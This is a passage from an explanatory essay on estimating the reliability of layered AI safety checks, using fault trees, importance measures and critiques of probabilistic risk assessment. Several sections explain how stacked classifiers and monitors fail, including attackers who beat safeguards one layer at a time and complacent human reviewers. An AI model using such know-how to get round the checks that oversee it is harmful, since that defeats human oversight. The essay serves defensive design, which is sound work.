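The 0.857 is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, where 0.94 is the chance that the surroundings guarantee holds when the plan guarantee does, and 0.96 is the chance that the movement guarantee holds when the other two do. These inputs imply that the plan and surroundings guarantees fail together on 4.3% of tasks instead of 2%, so 0.857 can't be compared directly with 0.826.

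The example also shows that strong layers in a series can't make up for a weak one. If poor sensors reduce the surroundings guarantee to 0.75, the system can't do better than 0.75, even with a perfect plan and perfect movement. That is below the lowest figure possible before the sensors deteriorated.

### The case against the numbers

Critics doubt that anyone can produce meaningful probabilities for AI accidents. The usual calculation needs a list of everything that might go wrong, and Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that language models are too new and complex for such a list. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, consider reliability block diagrams insufficient because a neural network has no parts like a power station's generators and transformers, which have known failure rates, and because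 an AI system may itself discover new ways to fail.

Attackers are another difficulty because, unlike a failing pump, they look for the moment when the backup is weakest. If all 1,000 people asking for a worm learned the best way to disguise their request, the input classifier's 10% miss rate would no longer apply, and the change would be hard to predict from past data.

Data are also scarce, especially on how failures are related. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten parameters has 45. Most models treat the parameters as independent. No one can check forecasts of catastrophes against past ones, because the catastrophes haven't happened. A very detailed model may therefore seem more accurate than it is.

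Breaking an event into many stages can also mislead, even when each estimate looks sensible. Suppose harm requires ten steps and an analyst gives each an 80% chance. The product is 11%. But if the first few steps succeed, the attacker is probably skilled, and each later step may be more likely to succeed than it first seemed. If the right conditional probability is 95% for every step, the product is 60%. Analysts may also miss alternative routes that skip a step. These errors make the risk look too small when the stages are steps to harm, and they can make a system look less safe than it is when the stages are things that must all go right.

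### Replies and non-probabilistic methods

Analysts can partly address the problem with stages by asking for each probability on the assumption that all earlier steps have succeeded, and by comparing the product with an estimate of the whole event. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that small steps are easier to estimate but that experts may imagine a different route at each one. They avoid splitting a step when good data exist for the whole step, and they leave out steps an attacker doesn't need.

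Because data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands, often a factor of ten wide, instead of exact probabilities. They also ask assessors to record the reasons for each estimate. Bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they don't reveal unknown hazards.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different totals for the damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order. Many decisions depend only on the ranking, which can stay the same despite large errors in the estimates. In the worm example, halving the output classifier's miss rate prevents 2.5 working worms a year, and closing the server bypass prevents 0.25. Improving the classifier would still be the better choice if the first figure were three times too high and the second three times too low. However, a developer who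 needs to show that risk is below a legal limit can't rely on a ranking and needs an upper bound that allows for hazards nobody has listed.

Some methods need no probabilities. Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military planning and other fields. These include safety margins, systems that shut down safely when something unexpected happens, decoys for attackers, and random changes that make a defence harder to predict. A safe shutdown can work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the fault, which is an advantage over a fault tree. An analyst can also draw a fault tree without numbers to look for single points of failure.

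The evidence for the catalogue is thin so far. In a study of a system that used a language model to answer questions, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the project had already used or considered another 31%. The study covered made-up answers but not attackers. Such lists also don't show how large a margin to leave or which of two strategies to pay for. Gutfraind and Bier expect a shift towards probabilities as data accumulate. For now, it seems sensible to use rough estimates to compare known hazards and to keep safe defaults for unknown ones.

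### What another check is worth

Suppose a developer has one check and is considering a second, with a veto for each. Write p₁ for the first check's miss rate and c for the chance that the second check misses a hazard that the first has missed. The second check lowers the joint miss rate by

p₁ × (1 − c)

Suppose the existing check misses 10% of hazards (p₁ = 10%) and there are two candidates for a second check. One is similar to the existing check. It misses only 8% of all hazards but half of those the existing check misses, so adding it lowers the combined miss rate by 10% × 0.5 = 5 percentage points. The other works differently and misses 30% of hazards, both overall and among those the existing check misses, so adding it lowers the combined miss rate by 10% × 0.7 = 7 points. The less accurate check is therefore the better addition, which is consistent with the agent-action tests, where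 accuracy alone did not predict a check's value.

The developer can measure c by running each candidate on hazards that the existing check has missed. This takes many test cases if the existing check is good. With a 2% miss rate, the developer needs about 5,000 hazards to collect 100 misses. To make a decision, the developer multiplies the result by the number of hazards and their severity, then subtracts the cost of running the check and of the extra harmless cases it blocks.

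The same question arises for improving a check that is already there. Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, measures how much the chance of system failure changes for each unit of change in one part's chance of failure. When that part fails independently of the rest, its importance is

I = P(system fails if the part fails) − P(system fails if the part works)

In a series structure, the weakest part has the highest importance. For the care-home robot with independent guarantees, the weakest is the surroundings guarantee, which has an importance of 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, compared with 0.855 for movement and 0.828 for the plan. Raising this guarantee by one percentage point therefore raises the system's reliability by 0.874 percentage points.

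In a parallel structure, the strongest part has the highest importance. If two independent checks miss 20% and 5% of hazards, the weaker one has an importance of 0.05 and the stronger one 0.20. Lowering the miss rate by one percentage point therefore helps more in the stronger check, but it means removing a fifth of that check's misses, compared with a twentieth of the weaker one's. Halving either miss rate cuts the joint rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer should multiply each check's importance by the improvement that the available money could buy. Halving either rate has the same effect only if both checks face the same hazards. In the four-check example, halving a late check's miss rate prevented about a hundred times as much harm as halving an early one's.

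Calculating importance for shared causes can completely change the priorities. In the example with inaccurate tests, the release gate and the classifier together miss 40% of hazards if the test results are too low and 0.25% if they are accurate. The difference, about 0.40, is the importance of test accuracy. The next highest importance, 0.08, belongs to the classifier's miss rate when the test results are too low. Halving the chance of inaccurate tests would cut the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 2.2%, but a developer who ranked only the two checks would not consider this improvement.

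### When one strong layer beats several weak ones

Money for safety is limited, so adding layers can make each one weaker. If each unit of effort halves the miss rate of whichever check receives it, and the checks are independent, it makes no difference how a developer divides the effort. In practice, the first improvements to a check are often the easiest, which favours spreading effort over several. But a new check may need a lot of work before it catches anything, so a small team may do better to concentrate on one.

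Shared weaknesses strengthen the case for one strong layer over several weaker ones. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of hazards together miss 0.8%, which beats one check that misses 2%. If a common cause makes all three miss the same 1.3% of hazards, the stack of three loses its advantage. A capable attacker can be such a cause, because someone who can defeat one ordinary safeguard may defeat any number with little extra effort. It therefore makes sense to compare the strong layer with the stack's joint miss rate, measured against capable attackers, and to look for layers that need different skills to defeat.

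Attackers who can tell which layer stopped them have another advantage. Suppose each of three layers lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who has to beat all three at once with random attempts needs about a million tries on average. If the attacker can find a trick that beats one layer and keep using it while working on the next, the average falls to about 300. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal message whichever layer blocked the attempt, and by suspending accounts that keep trying. Even so, they need to test the stack against people who attack it one layer at a time.

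Extra layers can also interfere with one another and make the whole system harder to understand. The seven-layer chatbot stack, for example, refused far more harmless prompts than separate tests had predicted. These problems are a reason to remove layers that add little, which the formula for a second check can identify. Relying on a single layer would still be risky, because even one that looks very strong may have an unknown hole.

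### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a more radical objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites. He argued that adding guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons.

A new protection can itself cause an accident. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. An AI monitor that can read private messages or control an agent's tools is also a new target for attackers. If it cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 1% to 0.2% but has a 1% chance of causing one itself, the total chance rises to about 1.2%. With a 0.1% chance of causing one, the total would fall to about 0.3%, and the monitor would be well worth having. Designers should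 therefore include the monitor's own failures in the fault tree and give it as little access as possible.

Sagan's second reason is that people make less effort when they expect others to catch a problem. A reviewer who knows that a classifier has already passed an agent's action may approve it without much thought, and an evaluation team may test less if it expects the runtime checks to be good. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of hazards, and adding a classifier that misses 30% makes the reviewer less careful, so that they miss 70%. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, together they miss 21%, slightly more than the reviewer did alone. Developers can record the reviewer's judgement first, as Ghanem suggests, and can also add known hazards to the queue to measure whether the reviewer's attention is falling.

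The third reason is overcompensation, when people respond to better protection by taking more risks. A company that halves its agents' joint miss rate might then let them handle twice as many dangerous tasks, which would leave the expected harm unchanged. The company may still benefit from the extra work its agents do, but it would be no safer. It can prevent this by setting a limit on total expected harm before it adds the check, and by requiring a new estimate whenever it gives its agents more access.
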